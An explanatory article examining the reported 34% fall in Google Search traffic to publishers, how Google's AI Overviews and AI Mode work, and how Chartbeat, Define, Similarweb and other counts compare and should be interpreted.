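# The 34% fall in Google Search traffic to publishers

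## How Google sends readers to publishers, and what its AI answers change

Google Search is the world's largest search engine, with about 90% of the market, according to a figure cited in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026). Many publishers of news, magazines and reference sites depend on it for readers. Since May 2024 Google has put AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above the links on some of its results pages. The summaries draw on publishers' pages and link to some of them, but readers who have already found the answer have less reason to open a link. In 2026 the news outlet Axios used data from Chartbeat, a company that measures readership for publishers, to report that publishers' page views from Google Search had fallen 34% in a year. Publishers argue that AI answers take their traffic, while Google maintains that these features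 help people find websites.

### From a search to a page view

Suppose someone types "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds" into Google, an example from Google's guide for website owners. Google returns a page of links to outside websites, including a gardening magazine, and often some advertisements. Clicking the magazine's link is an *organic click*, which is a click from the results page to an outside website through a link that nobody paid Google to place. A search that leads to no organic clicks is a *zero-click search*.

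After the click, the browser loads the magazine's article and normally tells the magazine's server which site the visitor came from, so the magazine knows the visit began at Google. A *page view* is counted each time a page loads, so a visitor who goes on to two more articles produces three page views from one click. *Referral traffic* means visits or page views that reach a site through a link on another service. Some counts of it measure visits and others page views, and the two can change by different amounts.

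The *click-through rate* is the share of the times Google shows a link that somebody clicks it. If Google shows the magazine's link 10,000 times in a month and people click it 500 times, the rate is 5%. If those visitors load 1.4 pages each on average, the magazine gets 700 page views. In general:

> page views from search = times Google shows the link × click-through rate × pages loaded per visit

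A fall in page views can start in any of the three. An AI summary that satisfies the searcher lowers the click-through rate. A *core update*, a broad change to how Google ranks pages, can reduce how often Google shows a link even if its AI features stay the same. Google sometimes makes both kinds of change at once. In November 2026, it announced a new AI model for Search, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a couple of days after a core update had begun. In *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*, Schwartz (2026) objected to the overlap. A site that lost visitors that month could not tell from its own traffic which change was responsible.

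The magazine earns money from the visit mostly through ads, which load with the page, so revenue tends to follow page views. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, opened the pages that AI Overviews cited and found display ads on at least 50.6% of them. A visit from search also gives the magazine a chance to sell a subscription to a new reader, or to gain a regular reader who later comes straight to the site, which publishers call direct traffic. The lawn article is *evergreen content*, publishers' term for explainers, how-to guides and reviews that draw search visits for months or years, while a breaking news story may draw them for a day or two.

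Some publishers depend on Google much more than others, and a publisher's dependence can change. Digiday's *How publishers are modeling* reports that Time magazine once got 60% of its traffic from Google and now gets 51%, while direct traffic rose from 22% in 2023 to about 30%. Because these are shares of total traffic, Google's share could have fallen even if page views from Google rose, as long as other sources grew faster. The figures alone do not establish that Time lost visitors from Google.

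Google also sends readers to publishers without a search. Google Discover is a feed of suggested articles on phones, and Google News is a separate site and app that gathers headlines from many outlets. Google reports traffic from Search, Discover and Google News separately in Search Console, its free reporting tool for site owners. It also kept Search and Discover separate when it added reports on AI features (*Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console*, 2026). The channels can move in opposite directions. One large lifestyle publisher told Digiday that its Discover traffic was growing while its search traffic declined, so a combined count of its traffic from Google would hide part of the decline.

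### How Google makes an AI Overview

Google answered some questions on the results page well before it used AI to write the answers. Knowledge panels are boxes of facts about a person, place or thing from a Google database called the Knowledge Graph. Featured snippets are passages from a single web page, shown near the top of the results with a link. Someone who wanted a capital city or a film's release date could already get the answer without clicking, so only an increase in these zero-click searches over their earlier level can count as an effect of AI Overviews.

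For an AI Overview, Google instead combines several pages into new text, so it can cover questions that no single fact or passage would settle. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) gives two conditions for showing one: it should add something to what people would already get from Search, and Google's systems should have high confidence in its quality. Google tends to hold overviews back on sensitive subjects and breaking news. It does not publish the exact criteria, so outsiders run searches themselves to estimate the *trigger rate*, the share of searches on which an overview appears. Xu and colleagues found a rate of 13.7% for trending US searches in spring 2026, but 64.7% for those phrased as questions. The lawn guide is therefore more exposed to overviews than a report on this morning's vote, because it is not breaking news and people are more likely to search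 for it with a question.

Google described the next steps in *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, a page it published on 24 November 2026 that Schwartz quotes at length. Google starts with the ordinary ranked results for the search and passes short extracts from those pages to a customised version of Gemini, its family of AI models. The model may also run several related searches, which Google calls query fan-out. For the lawn question, Google gives "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals" as two likely ones. The model then writes its summary from the retrieved text, so it does not have to rely only on what it learned in training. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding. Finally, Google attaches links to pages that support the summary.

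Google checks an AI answer for safety and policy and compares its claims with reliable sources before showing it to anyone, according to documentation quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Google's New Documentation Shows How AI Search Ranks Web Pages*. The comparison with sources lets some errors through. Xu and colleagues split the overviews they collected into 98,020 separate claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them. In most of these cases, the pages they could retrieve did not address the claim; less often, the pages contradicted it.

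Which sites get the links matters more to publishers. The same researchers found that 29.8% of the websites cited in overviews did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same search. They take this as a sign that Google selects sources for overviews differently from how it ranks ordinary results. Query fan-out may explain much of the difference, since a page that ranks well for "best herbicides for lawns" can be cited in the answer to a question about weeds. Either way, a publisher at the top of the ordinary results can appear below an overview that cites other sites.

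Google also keeps changing the design of the links. In October 2024 it added links inside the text of the summaries. Venkatachary (2024) said in *AI Overviews in Search are coming to more places around the world* that this and an earlier redesign had increased traffic to the cited sites in testing. More recently, the links have moved down. Search Engine Roundtable's *Daily Search Forum Recap* (2026) for 24 November cites data in which the first link in the text appeared in the first third of the answer about half the time, down from over 75% a few months earlier.

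For two years, publishers could keep Google's AI features from quoting their pages only by using a block that also removed the description under their ordinary search listings. In June 2026, Google began testing a switch that removes a site from the AI features alone. The test was open to some British site owners, and Google promised in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* that using the switch would not affect a site's ranking elsewhere. The switch became available worldwide on 31 August, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Console AI Reports Rolled Out Worldwide*.

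Publishers also couldn't see their clicks from AI answers separately for most of the period in dispute. Search Console included those clicks in its total for Search until 1 December 2026, when Google began listing them separately, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Reveals AI Click Data & How It Picks Sources*. Until then, anyone outside Google had to measure the overviews' effect on clicks indirectly.

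### AI Mode

AI Mode is a separate, conversational page in Google Search. It replaces the usual list of links with a longer AI answer that contains links, and it keeps the earlier context when people ask follow-up questions. It uses query fan-out more heavily than AI Overviews do and produces an AI answer for far more searches. Google's *AI features and your website* says the two features may use different models and techniques, so a page that Google cites in one may be missing from the other.

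The important difference for publishers is that an AI Overview leaves the ordinary results below it for anyone who scrolls, while AI Mode usually shows only the links inside its answer. However, people originally had to open a tab to use AI Mode, whereas AI Overviews appear in ordinary searches whether or not people want them.

### The rollout

Google first tested AI Overviews on people who had signed up for experiments. On 14 May 2024, Elizabeth Reid, who runs Google's search business, announced in *Generative AI in Search* (Reid, 2024) that AI Overviews would start reaching everyone in the United States that week. Google added more countries in August, and on 28 October it began expanding the feature to more than 100 countries and territories.

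AI Overviews came later to most of the European Union. *We're bringing the helpfulness of AI Overviews to more countries in Europe* (Budaraju, 2025) announced a launch on 25 March 2025 in Switzerland and eight EU countries, including Germany, Italy and Spain, at first only for signed-in adults. By 20 May 2025, Google said the feature was available in more than 200 countries and territories. France was the last EU country without it, according to EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service. Google launched AI Overviews and AI Mode together there on 22 July 2026, and French publishers' associations complained in GESTE's *Déploiement d'AI Overviews et AI Mode en France* (2026) that they had learned of the launch at the same time as the public. Because the rollout was uneven, researchers could compare readers in places that had the feature with readers in places that did not yet have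 it.

AI Mode spread faster. It began in March 2025 as an experiment for paying subscribers, opened to all US users on 20 May 2025, and reached more than 200 countries and territories on 7 October 2025 (Budaraju, 2025, *AI Mode is now available in more languages and locations*).

At its developer conference on 19 May 2026, Google brought AI Overviews and AI Mode closer together. Axios' *Google unveils broad new push to put AI everywhere* (2026) describes a redesigned search box that expands for long questions and suggests how to word them. Google also let people type a follow-up question directly under an AI Overview and continue in AI Mode, so an ordinary search can now turn into an AI conversation without anyone opening a tab. By then AI Mode had passed one billion monthly users, according to Google's *A new era for AI Search*. The models behind both features have also changed repeatedly,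 so a study of searches made in 2024 measured an earlier, weaker version of the product.

### Substitution or discovery

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan frame the dispute as two competing hypotheses. Under the *substitution hypothesis*, searchers get what they came for from the summary on Google's page, and the ordinary links, now further down, lose clicks. Under the *discovery hypothesis*, the summary makes searching easier, so people search more, ask harder questions and follow links to sites they would not otherwise have found.

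Google has offered three pieces of evidence that its AI answers help readers discover publishers' pages, and each concerns a different part of the multiplication above. In its launch post, *Generative AI in Search*, Google said that a link in an AI Overview gets more clicks than the same page would get as a traditional listing. That may well be true, but publishers could still be worse off overall. The comparison covers only the pages Google cites, and the uncited pages in the same results could lose more clicks than the cited ones gain.

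Reid (2025) reported in *AI in Search* that AI Overviews had raised use of Google by over 10% in its biggest markets, such as the United States and India, for the kinds of search that trigger them. The figure comes from an internal experiment that ran from September 2024 to April 2025 and compared people who saw AI Overviews with people who did not. This is a sound way to measure the effect on searches, but Reid gave no matching figure for clicks. If searches rise by 10%, publishers still get fewer visits in total if clicks per search fall by more than about 9% (1 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.91).

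Google's third claim is that the remaining clicks are of higher quality, meaning that visitors are more likely to spend longer on the site. If those visitors also open more pages, page views would fall less than clicks. Google has not published the data behind this claim.

Publishers once made a similar complaint about Google News, but most of the research that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan review contradicted them. Traffic to other publishers fell when Google News dropped Associated Press articles, and Spanish publishers lost visits when the service became unavailable in Spain. The two researchers doubt that these results apply to AI Overviews, because an AI Overview can supply the whole answer, while a page of headlines mostly sends people elsewhere for the story.

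Both hypotheses could also be true, but for different sites. In a November 2026 interview, summarised by Search Engine Roundtable, Reid said people want "AI and the web", and gave examples of websites that AI can easily replace and others that it cannot.

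## What Chartbeat measured and what Axios reported

The 34% figure first appeared on 17 March 2026, in Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines*. Chartbeat had given Axios the data exclusively, and later released it in a report of its own, *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026). Axios reported two results about search:

- Page views from Google Search fell 34% from December 2024 to December 2025, across all the sites in Chartbeat's data.
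- Referral traffic from all traditional search engines fell over two years, by 60% at small publishers, 47% at medium-sized publishers and 22% at large ones.

The size figures cover more than Google Search. Chartbeat describes Google Search and Google Discover as the two main sources within search, so its search category appears to include Discover as well as rival engines such as Bing. This matters because traffic from Discover fell much less than traffic from Google Search in the year to December 2025, by 15% according to Axios and 16% according to Chartbeat.

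The period covered by the figures for each publisher size is also uncertain. Axios says two years, but Chartbeat's chart of the same three numbers is labeled "YoY" (year over year), and Chartbeat's *Pageviews are down, but AI's impact is complicated* repeats them without giving a period. If the chart's label is right, small publishers' 60% loss happened over one year rather than two.

Neither result measures the effect of AI. Chartbeat can record visits that come from Google, but it can't record searches that end without a visit. Its data would show the same kind of fall whether the cause was a ranking change, a quieter year for news or AI Overviews that answered readers' questions.

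In its report for the last quarter of 2025, Chartbeat called the decline in search "likely a result of AI's growing impact on search", according to Search Engine Journal's *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers*. In the next quarter's report, Chartbeat attributed the decline partly to AI. These are reasonable guesses, but Chartbeat did not test them.

### How the March figure came back in August

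Jim VandeHei, who runs Axios, wrote in *Publishers are losing Google traffic as AI answers replace links* (31 July 2026) that Google Search traffic to publishers had fallen 34% "over the past year". He linked to the March report, but its 34% figure was for a year that had ended seven months earlier, so his wording made an old figure look current. He also wrote that Google had "basically stopped sending people to websites". That claim is much stronger than the data he cited, because after a 34% fall Google still sends about two thirds of the page views it sent before.

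The next day the Russian news site Life.ru presented the numbers as new findings from Axios. Its headline, *ИИ-режим Google лишил издателей 34% трафика за год* (2026), translates as "Google's AI Mode has deprived publishers of 34% of their traffic in a year". The regional site ProKazan ran much the same story, *Из-за ИИ-режима Google издатели потеряли 34% переходов за год*. Both sites changed the 60% figure for small publishers to "up to 60%", although Chartbeat had given 60% as the figure for the whole group.

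Both named AI Mode as the cause, which neither Axios nor Chartbeat had done. AI Mode could have contributed, but AI Overviews also expanded to many more countries in the same year, and the data cannot separate their effects. ProKazan also cited AI Mode's billion monthly users, a figure from May 2026, five months after the period Chartbeat measured.

Axios appears not to have published any new figures of its own in August. Its next data report on news traffic came out on 19 September. *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) used estimates from a different company, Similarweb, which showed visits to top US news sites falling from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026. This 30% fall covers visits from every source, so it neither updates nor confirms the 34%.

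### The sites in the count

Chartbeat's clients put its tracking code on their pages, which lets the company add up page views across all their sites. Its March analysis used more than 4,000 sites in 70 countries, with about 7.2 billion page views a week in 2025. That is roughly 31 billion a month, while the company advertises that it tracks more than 50 billion. Chartbeat seems to have left part of its network out of the analysis, and it does not explain which part.

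The sites are Chartbeat's clients, so they are not a random sample of the web. Search Engine Journal pointed out that they skew towards news and media. Google tends not to show AI Overviews for breaking news, so the data could understate the effect of AI answers on other kinds of sites. Recipe sites and how-to guides might have shown a steeper fall.

Adding all the sites together also gives the big ones most of the weight. A site with 200,000 page views a day counts as much as 40 sites with 5,000 each. The 34% is the change in the combined total, so a typical publisher in the network could have lost much more or less.

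Chartbeat sells products that help publishers build direct relationships with readers and keep them moving from one article to the next. It recommends both in its report, which ends with an invitation to request a demo. But it doesn't seem to have played up the losses to sell these products. Chartbeat argues against alarm in most of the report, on the grounds that total page views fell only about 6% from 2024 to 2025.

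When a reader comes from Google to the gardening magazine's lawn guide and then opens two more articles, Chartbeat assigns the first page view to Google Search and the other two to *internal traffic*, its name for page views that begin on another page of the same site. The 34% fall is therefore close to the fall in arrivals from Google. If that reader stops coming, the magazine loses three page views, but Chartbeat's count for Google Search drops by only one.

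Some visits arrive without the address of the page the reader came from. If they don't look like direct visits, Chartbeat classifies them as *dark social*, which it thinks comes mostly from links that people share by email, text message or app. Dark social grew from 7.1% of page views in July 2024 to 11.3% in July 2026, gaining about as many percentage points as Google Search lost.

If some visits from Google had started to arrive without a referring address, Chartbeat would have counted them as visits of unknown origin, and part of the reported fall would reflect a change in classification rather than a loss of visits. Chartbeat reports no sign of this and interprets the growth in visits without an address as a real increase in private sharing. That may well be right, but its referral data can't rule out the other explanation.

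Chartbeat does not say whether the same sites appear in both Decembers. When a client leaves, its page views from Google drop out of the data even though no reader has changed their habits. However, a shrinking client list would reduce page views from every source, and total page views fell far less than those from Google Search. Client turnover could explain the difference only if the sites that left depended on Google much more than the sites that stayed or joined.

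### The high starting point

A 34% fall in a year could mean that publishers lost a third of their usual Google traffic, or that they started from an unusually good month. Another set of Chartbeat figures goes back further and helps distinguish between these explanations.

Chartbeat supplied traffic data to the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, for its *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026). The data covers 2,576 sites, 797 of them in the United States. Traffic from Google Search fell 33% worldwide and 38% at the US sites between November 2024 and November 2025. *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025* (Tobitt, 2026) also gives smaller falls since May 2023, of 21% worldwide and 22% in the US.

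Both comparisons end in November 2025, so traffic must have risen between May 2023 and November 2024. To find out by how much, set the level in May 2023 at 100. By November 2025, worldwide traffic stood at 79. Because that was 67% of the level a year earlier:

> worldwide level in November 2024 = 79 ÷ 0.67 ≈ 118
>
> US level in November 2024 = 78 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 126

Publishers were getting about 18% more traffic from Google Search in late 2024 than in May 2023, and US publishers about 26% more. By November 2025, publishers' Google traffic was down about a third from November 2024, but only about a fifth from May 2023.

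The US presidential election on 5 November 2024 is an obvious reason for the high level, and the larger rise at US sites fits this explanation. Similarweb's count of visits to US news sites from all sources peaked that month. Chartbeat also notes that more than a billion people voted worldwide in 2024, including in India, Indonesia and Britain.

The election probably does not explain the whole rise, even in the US. Axios' 34% fall is measured from December 2024, after the vote, yet it is as large as the fall from November. If election searches had inflated only November's traffic, the fall from December should have been smaller. The comparison is rough, because the two analyses cover different sets of sites and the change of president kept producing news through December. A surge of interest in the news should also have lifted traffic from Discover, but by the same arithmetic, that traffic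 was only about 4% higher worldwide in November 2024 than in May 2023.

Some of the 18% could also be an ordinary seasonal difference between May and November, because searches vary with holidays, sports seasons and school terms. Comparing one November with the next avoids that problem, but an unusual starting year could still distort the result.

Three points in time can't show whether late 2024 was a brief peak or a level that publishers would otherwise have kept. If it was a peak, part of the fall in 2025 was a return to normal. The Reuters Institute wrote that it was not clear how much of the decline came from AI Overviews.

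The timing in the US does not fit neatly with a simple explanation based on AI. AI Overviews had been running there for six months by November 2024, when Google traffic was still well above its level in May 2023. Election searches could have hidden an early loss, but Chartbeat dates the steep part of the fall mainly from the middle of 2025.

### Newer figures

Chartbeat has since published a longer comparison, based on two years of data, in its *2026 Publisher Playbook*. According to Search Engine Journal's September 2026 coverage of the guide, traffic from Google Search fell 40.2% from July 2025 to July 2026, after falling 21.9% the year before. Traffic from Discover fell 34.3%, after falling 6.6% the year before.

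The 34% fall from December to December lies between the two July figures in both size and date, which suggests that the decline was speeding up. Combining the 34% and 40.2% falls to get a total for a longer period would count some losses twice, because both include the second half of 2025.

Chartbeat's quarterly reports show a drop in the same period. Search engines of all kinds supplied 21% of page views at North American publishers in the third quarter of 2025, 16% in the fourth, and 12% in the third quarter of 2026. More than half of the year's drop came by the fourth quarter of 2025. Search's share fell in nine of Chartbeat's ten regions, most of all in Central Asia, from 53% to 33%. In Africa it rose from 41% to 46%.

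### Counts and shares

The quarterly figures are shares of page views, so they could fall without any loss of readers from search, as Time magazine's figures could. The table shows two ways a site's share of page views from Google Search could fall from 9% to about 5%.

| | All page views | From Google Search | Google Search's share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At the start | 1,000,000 | 90,000 | 9.0% |
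| Later, if Google Search sends fewer readers | 860,000 | 42,000 | 4.9% |
| Later, if only other sources grow | 1,800,000 | 90,000 | 5.0% |

In the first case the site has lost more than half of its page views from Google Search, and in the other it has lost none.

The playbook has the same ambiguity. In it, Chartbeat reports that Google Search's share of page views fell from about 9% in July 2024 to 5% in July 2026, a relative drop of nearly 46%. But as Search Engine Journal noticed, the playbook doesn't specify whether the annual falls of 21.9% and 40.2% are in the number of page views or in the share. In *Google Search cai 40% num ano como fonte de tráfego dos publishers* (2026), the Portuguese business site ECO took the 40.2% to be a fall in traffic.

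Arithmetic supports ECO's reading. A fall of 21.9% leaves 78.1% of the original, and a further fall of 40.2% leaves 59.8% of that:

> 0.781 × 0.598 ≈ 0.467

The annual figures can't be falls in Google Search's share, which is what the two-year figure measures. Together, the two annual falls make a drop of about 53%, but Chartbeat puts the drop in share over the two years at 46%.

They do fit together if the annual figures are counts and total page views fell as well. The share that remains equals the count that remains divided by the total that remains, so:

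> total remaining = 0.467 ÷ 0.54 ≈ 0.86

Total page views would have to be about 14% lower in July 2026 than in July 2024.

Discover's figures also suggest that the annual figures are counts. Its annual falls of 6.6% and 34.3% compound to about 39%, while its share of page views fell 28.4%. Both are possible if total page views fell to 0.614 ÷ 0.716, or about 0.86, of their earlier level, which matches the result for Google Search. Search and Discover lost traffic at quite different rates, so the match would otherwise be a strange coincidence.

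A fall of 14% is larger than the fall in Chartbeat's published averages. Weekly page views fell about 6% from 2024 to 2025. The monthly average then fell from about 32 billion in 2025 to 31.1 billion in the first seven months of 2026, for a combined fall of roughly 9%. But averages smooth out busy months, and July 2024 was a very busy month for news. Britain held a general election, a gunman wounded Donald Trump at a rally, and Joe Biden gave up his campaign for re-election. Page views that month could easily have been several per cent above the year's average.

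If this is right, publishers in the network got less than half as many page views from Google Search in July 2026 as in July 2024. The loss is larger than the 46% drop in share because total page views also fell.

A source's share of referrals can rise even when it sends fewer readers. In the data that Tobitt reported, traffic from Google Search fell 21% between May 2023 and November 2025, but referrals from all outside sources fell 24%, partly because Facebook sent 43% fewer, so Google Search's share of outside referrals rose slightly.

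This helps to explain why Chartbeat's data looked reassuring as late as August 2025. Search Engine Roundtable's *Chartbeat: Traffic From Google To Publishers Stable Over Years* described figures for 565 US and UK news sites, where search had grown from 15.5% of traffic in January 2019 to 19% in July 2025. But in the playbook, Google Search traffic was already down 21.9% on the year in July 2025. The earlier figures were shares of total traffic, covered fewer sites, and included Discover, which had hardly fallen by then.

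Chartbeat's figures for how much publishers depend on Google Search also differ. *Five lessons from a year’s worth of audience data* put Google Search at more than 20% of traffic to news sites, even after the 33% fall to November 2025. The playbook put it at 9% of page views well before most of that fall.

The most likely explanation is that the two percentages are shares of different totals. Internal traffic, direct traffic and dark social made up 58.5% of page views in July 2024. Excluding them raises Google Search's share from 9% to about 22%. Chartbeat doesn't say which total it used, so a publisher comparing its own dependence on Google with the network's would have to guess.

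## Other counts of Google traffic to publishers

Chartbeat's is one of several counts of publishers' traffic from Google. The declines in the others range from slight to more than two thirds, and most of these counts come from publishers or companies that work for them.

### Figures from publishers and their advisers

Define Media Group, which manages search strategy for large American publishers, pooled Google's own click counts from Search Console for 64 of them. In the five quarters before AI Overviews launched, the 64 publishers together averaged 1.7 billion clicks from Google Search, apparently per quarter. Clicks have since fallen 42%, according to *US publishers see traffic boost for breaking news from Google Discover* (Tobitt, 2026). They first fell in the second quarter of 2024, by 16%, and never recovered. They fell again after Google expanded AI Overviews in May 2025.

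The timing suggests that AI Overviews contributed to the first drop, but they can hardly explain all of it. They launched on 14 May, about halfway through the quarter, so to cause the quarter's 16% fall alone, they would have had to cut clicks by about 30% from the first day across all searches, including those that showed no overview. A ranking change or an ordinary spring dip probably also contributed.

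At Define's 15 top brands, search traffic since November 2024 has fallen 40% for evergreen content, 48% for landing pages such as topic pages, and 19% for homepages, but has risen 2% for breaking news. The rise is surprising because the US presidential election was in November 2024. If the end of the election had caused most of the loss, news stories should have lost more traffic than product reviews. The election could still account for part of the evergreen loss if Define counted voting guides and similar explainers as evergreen.

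Ziff Davis, which owns the technology site CNET, lost about 37% of its organic Google referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%* (Southern, 2026). A year earlier the fall was about 23%. Together the two falls amount to a drop of about 51% (1 − 0.77 × 0.63). This is close to the fall of about 53% that Chartbeat found in page views from Google Search between July 2024 and July 2026.

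Sites that review products seem to have done especially badly. Similarweb estimates that US visits to CNET from organic search fell 54% in the year to October 2026, according to TheWrap's *AI Shopping Is Booming. For Publishers, Is This an Opportunity or Reckoning?*. Such visits to Tom's Guide, a rival owned by the British publisher Future, fell 64%.

People Inc., which owns *People*, Allrecipes and *Food & Wine*, has reported an even larger fall in search traffic, of 70% in two years. Its chief executive told investors that AI Overviews now appear at the top of 90% of the Google searches associated with its content. The company believes the biggest drops are over, because the fall slowed from 40% in the second quarter of 2026 to 22% in the third, according to AdExchanger's *With Search Traffic Down 70%, People Inc. Bets On Revenue*.

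Bauer Media, which publishes magazines in Britain, had a much smaller decline in 2025. Its audience director, Stuart Forrest, put the fall in single digits, even though organic search brings in more than 60% of its website traffic. In Tobitt (2026), *‘Search isn’t dead, it’s fragmenting’*, Forrest said that Bauer's golf and outdoor sites had gained traffic while its pages of car specifications had lost it heavily. The size of a car's boot, for example, is a single undisputed number that an AI Overview can supply.

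Digital Content Next, a trade association whose members include the New York Times and Condé Nast, found a smaller fall than Define did. It surveyed 19 of its roughly 40 member companies about eight weeks in May and June 2025. Their Google Search referrals fell by a median of 10% from the same weeks of 2024, according to Kint (2025), in *Facts*. The median fall was 7% for the 12 news companies and 14% for the seven others. These are year-on-year falls, although Jason Kint, who runs the association, wrote that traffic was down "over just eight weeks", which could suggest that the whole loss happened in two months.

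Most of those weeks in 2024 came after AI Overviews had launched in the United States. The survey therefore leaves out most of any loss at the launch and mainly measures the change over the following year. The association was also campaigning for regulators to restrict Google's use of publishers' work, and members who had lost traffic may have been more willing to respond.

### Estimates from outside

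Similarweb estimates visits to websites without access to each site's own records, so it can cover far more sites than Define, though less exactly. Graphite, a marketing agency, used Similarweb's data to compare 2025 with 2024 for the 40,000 biggest websites in the United States and found that organic traffic from Google fell only 2.5%. Tobitt reported that sites Similarweb classes as newspapers lost 11%, while its "world news and media" category gained 4%.

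Similarweb also estimated in July 2025 that search traffic worldwide had fallen 15% in a year, according to CJR's *Traffic Apocalypse* (2025). Graphite's estimate of the fall in the United States is smaller, although one might expect it to be larger because the United States had AI Overviews first. The two estimates cover different periods, and Graphite's restriction to big sites may explain part of the difference.

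Visits from organic search to the 50 biggest US news sites fell 42% between July 2024 and July 2026, according to the trade publication Press Gazette (Tobitt, 2026, *Traffic to 10 biggest US news websites down a third*). CNN's search visits fell 61%, while those to the newsletter platform Substack roughly quadrupled over three years. Press Gazette picked the 50 sites by their size in July 2026, which leaves out any site that had shrunk enough to drop off the list. The fall for the sites that were biggest in 2024 was therefore probably larger.

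Axios' September chart, also from Similarweb, shows a 30% fall in visits from all sources, but its unit is unclear. It puts top US news sites at 47.6 million visits in August 2026, though the New York Times alone had 406 million in July. The figure may be an average per site, since Press Gazette's 50 sites averaged 62 million visits each in July.

| Count | Sites | Period | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
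| Chartbeat | Over 4,000 in 70 countries | December 2024 to December 2025 | Page views from Google Search | −34% |
| Define Media Group | 64 US publishers | Before May 2024 to early 2026 | Clicks from Google Search | −42% |
| Digital Content Next | 19 member companies | May–June 2024 to May–June 2025 | Google Search referrals (median) | −10% |
| Ziff Davis | Its own sites | Third quarter, 2025 to 2026 | Organic Google referrals | about −37% |
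| Graphite, from Similarweb | 40,000 biggest US sites | 2024 to 2025 | Organic traffic from Google | −2.5% |
| Press Gazette | 50 biggest US news sites | July 2024 to July 2026 | Visits from organic search | −42% |
| Axios, from Similarweb | Top US news sites | November 2024 to August 2026 | Visits from all sources | −30% |

### Differences between regions

In the year to November 2025, Google Search traffic fell 38% at Chartbeat's US sites and 17% at its European ones. The earlier launch of AI Overviews in the United States should have made the US fall smaller. Americans had already had the feature for six months by November 2024, so the starting figure included any loss at launch. Most of the European Union got it during the year, so any loss at launch there would be part of the measured fall. For AI to explain the gap, its effect in the United States must have grown a lot during 2025,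 perhaps because overviews became more common or because AI Mode opened to all US users that May.

The election is a simpler explanation for part of the larger fall at US sites, since search traffic had risen more there than worldwide before the fall began. Tobitt reported that Discover traffic also fell more at US sites in the year to November 2025, by 29% compared with 21% worldwide. AI Overviews on search results pages could not have caused that directly.

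The regional figures for 2026 come from Chartbeat's quarterly reports. In North America, search's share of page views fell from 21% to 12% in the year to the third quarter. Chartbeat says total page views stayed level across its network. If they also stayed level in North America, page views from search there fell by about 43%.

In Africa, by contrast, search's share rose from 41% in the first quarter of 2026 to 48% in the second, according to Chartbeat's *Global audience insights from the second quarter of 2026*. ECO's *Tráfego de pesquisa nos publishers do Sul da Europa volta a recuar* (2026) reported that it then fell to 46% in the third quarter, when no region's share rose. Chartbeat has not explained the African rise. A lack of AI Overviews is unlikely to be the reason, because Google said they were available in more than 200 countries and territories by May 2025.

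These are all shares, and Southeast Asia shows how misleading they can be. Search's share there fell from 42% to 37% in the second quarter, while that of social media rose from 19% to 26%, according to ECO's *Tráfego de pesquisa nos publishers do Sul da Europa recua cinco pontos* (2026). Suppose that social traffic grew and nothing else changed. The other 81 page views in every original 100 would then make up 74% of a larger total:

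> new total = 81 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 109.5
>
> search's new share = 42 ÷ 109.5 ≈ 38%

Growth in social media could therefore account for most of the fall without search sending one reader fewer.

Chartbeat also describes the change in Southeast Asia as a fall of 5%. It means five percentage points, which is a relative fall of about 12%. Its report *Global audience insights from the first quarter of 2026* lists the Middle East among the regions with the steepest falls, but later as one of only two where search did not fall. Small movements in the regional figures are best ignored.

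### Google Discover

Traffic from Discover fell in every recent comparison of Chartbeat's network, with the latest showing a drop of about a third in the year to July 2026. But breaking news stories at Define's 15 top brands got 168% more traffic from Discover than in November 2024. Bauer also reported enough growth from Discover to offset its search losses.

The 168% covers only breaking news. A publisher could gain that much Discover traffic to its news stories and still lose Discover traffic overall if the feed stopped suggesting its recipes and reviews. Define found that breaking-news traffic from Search and Discover combined rose 103%, while the Search portion rose 2%, so Discover must already have supplied about 61% of the combined traffic in November 2024, and about 80% by the end of the comparison.

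Google's changes may also have favoured Define's clients. Most of their growth came after a core update in December 2025, which made many large publishers less visible in ordinary search. In February 2026 Google changed Discover to show more local material and less clickbait, and the clients lost a little of that growth.

The update came too late to affect Chartbeat's 2025 comparisons, but it falls within the year to July 2026, so dates can't resolve the conflict. Large American news brands may have gained at the expense of other sites in Chartbeat's worldwide network. Chartbeat would need to split its 2026 Discover figures by country and type of story to show whether that happened.

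By early 2026, Discover was sending Define's 64 publishers as much traffic as Search. The publishers therefore depend more on a feed that readers do not ask for and that Google can rearrange at any time. Forrest called Discover hard to predict or manage.

### Google's reply

Google gave its fullest answer in August 2025, when Reid wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (2025) that total organic clicks from Search to websites were "relatively stable year-over-year". Reid acknowledged that some sites were losing traffic but said that others were gaining it, especially those with forums, videos, podcasts and first-hand accounts. Reid also said that outside reports of dramatic falls often relied on flawed methods, isolated examples or changes that happened before the AI features launched.

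The total number of clicks Google sends to websites could be stable while publishers lose heavily. If publishers received 5% of those clicks, losing a third of them would lower the total by less than 2%. The 2.5% fall Graphite found across 40,000 sites fits Reid's statement quite well, but Similarweb's estimate of a 15% fall worldwide does not. Search specialists quoted in Tobitt (2025), *Google told to ‘stop the BS’*, argued that any overall stability was mostly benefiting the biggest sites.

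Reid's objections to outside reports apply to some counts better than others. CNET and People Inc. might be isolated examples, but Chartbeat's network of thousands of sites is harder to dismiss that way. Chartbeat's choice of sites does matter if readers have moved to forums and video platforms, because a network of mostly news and media sites would miss the traffic those platforms gained. The objection about timing does not fit Define's figures, which show the fall beginning in the quarter when AI Overviews launched.

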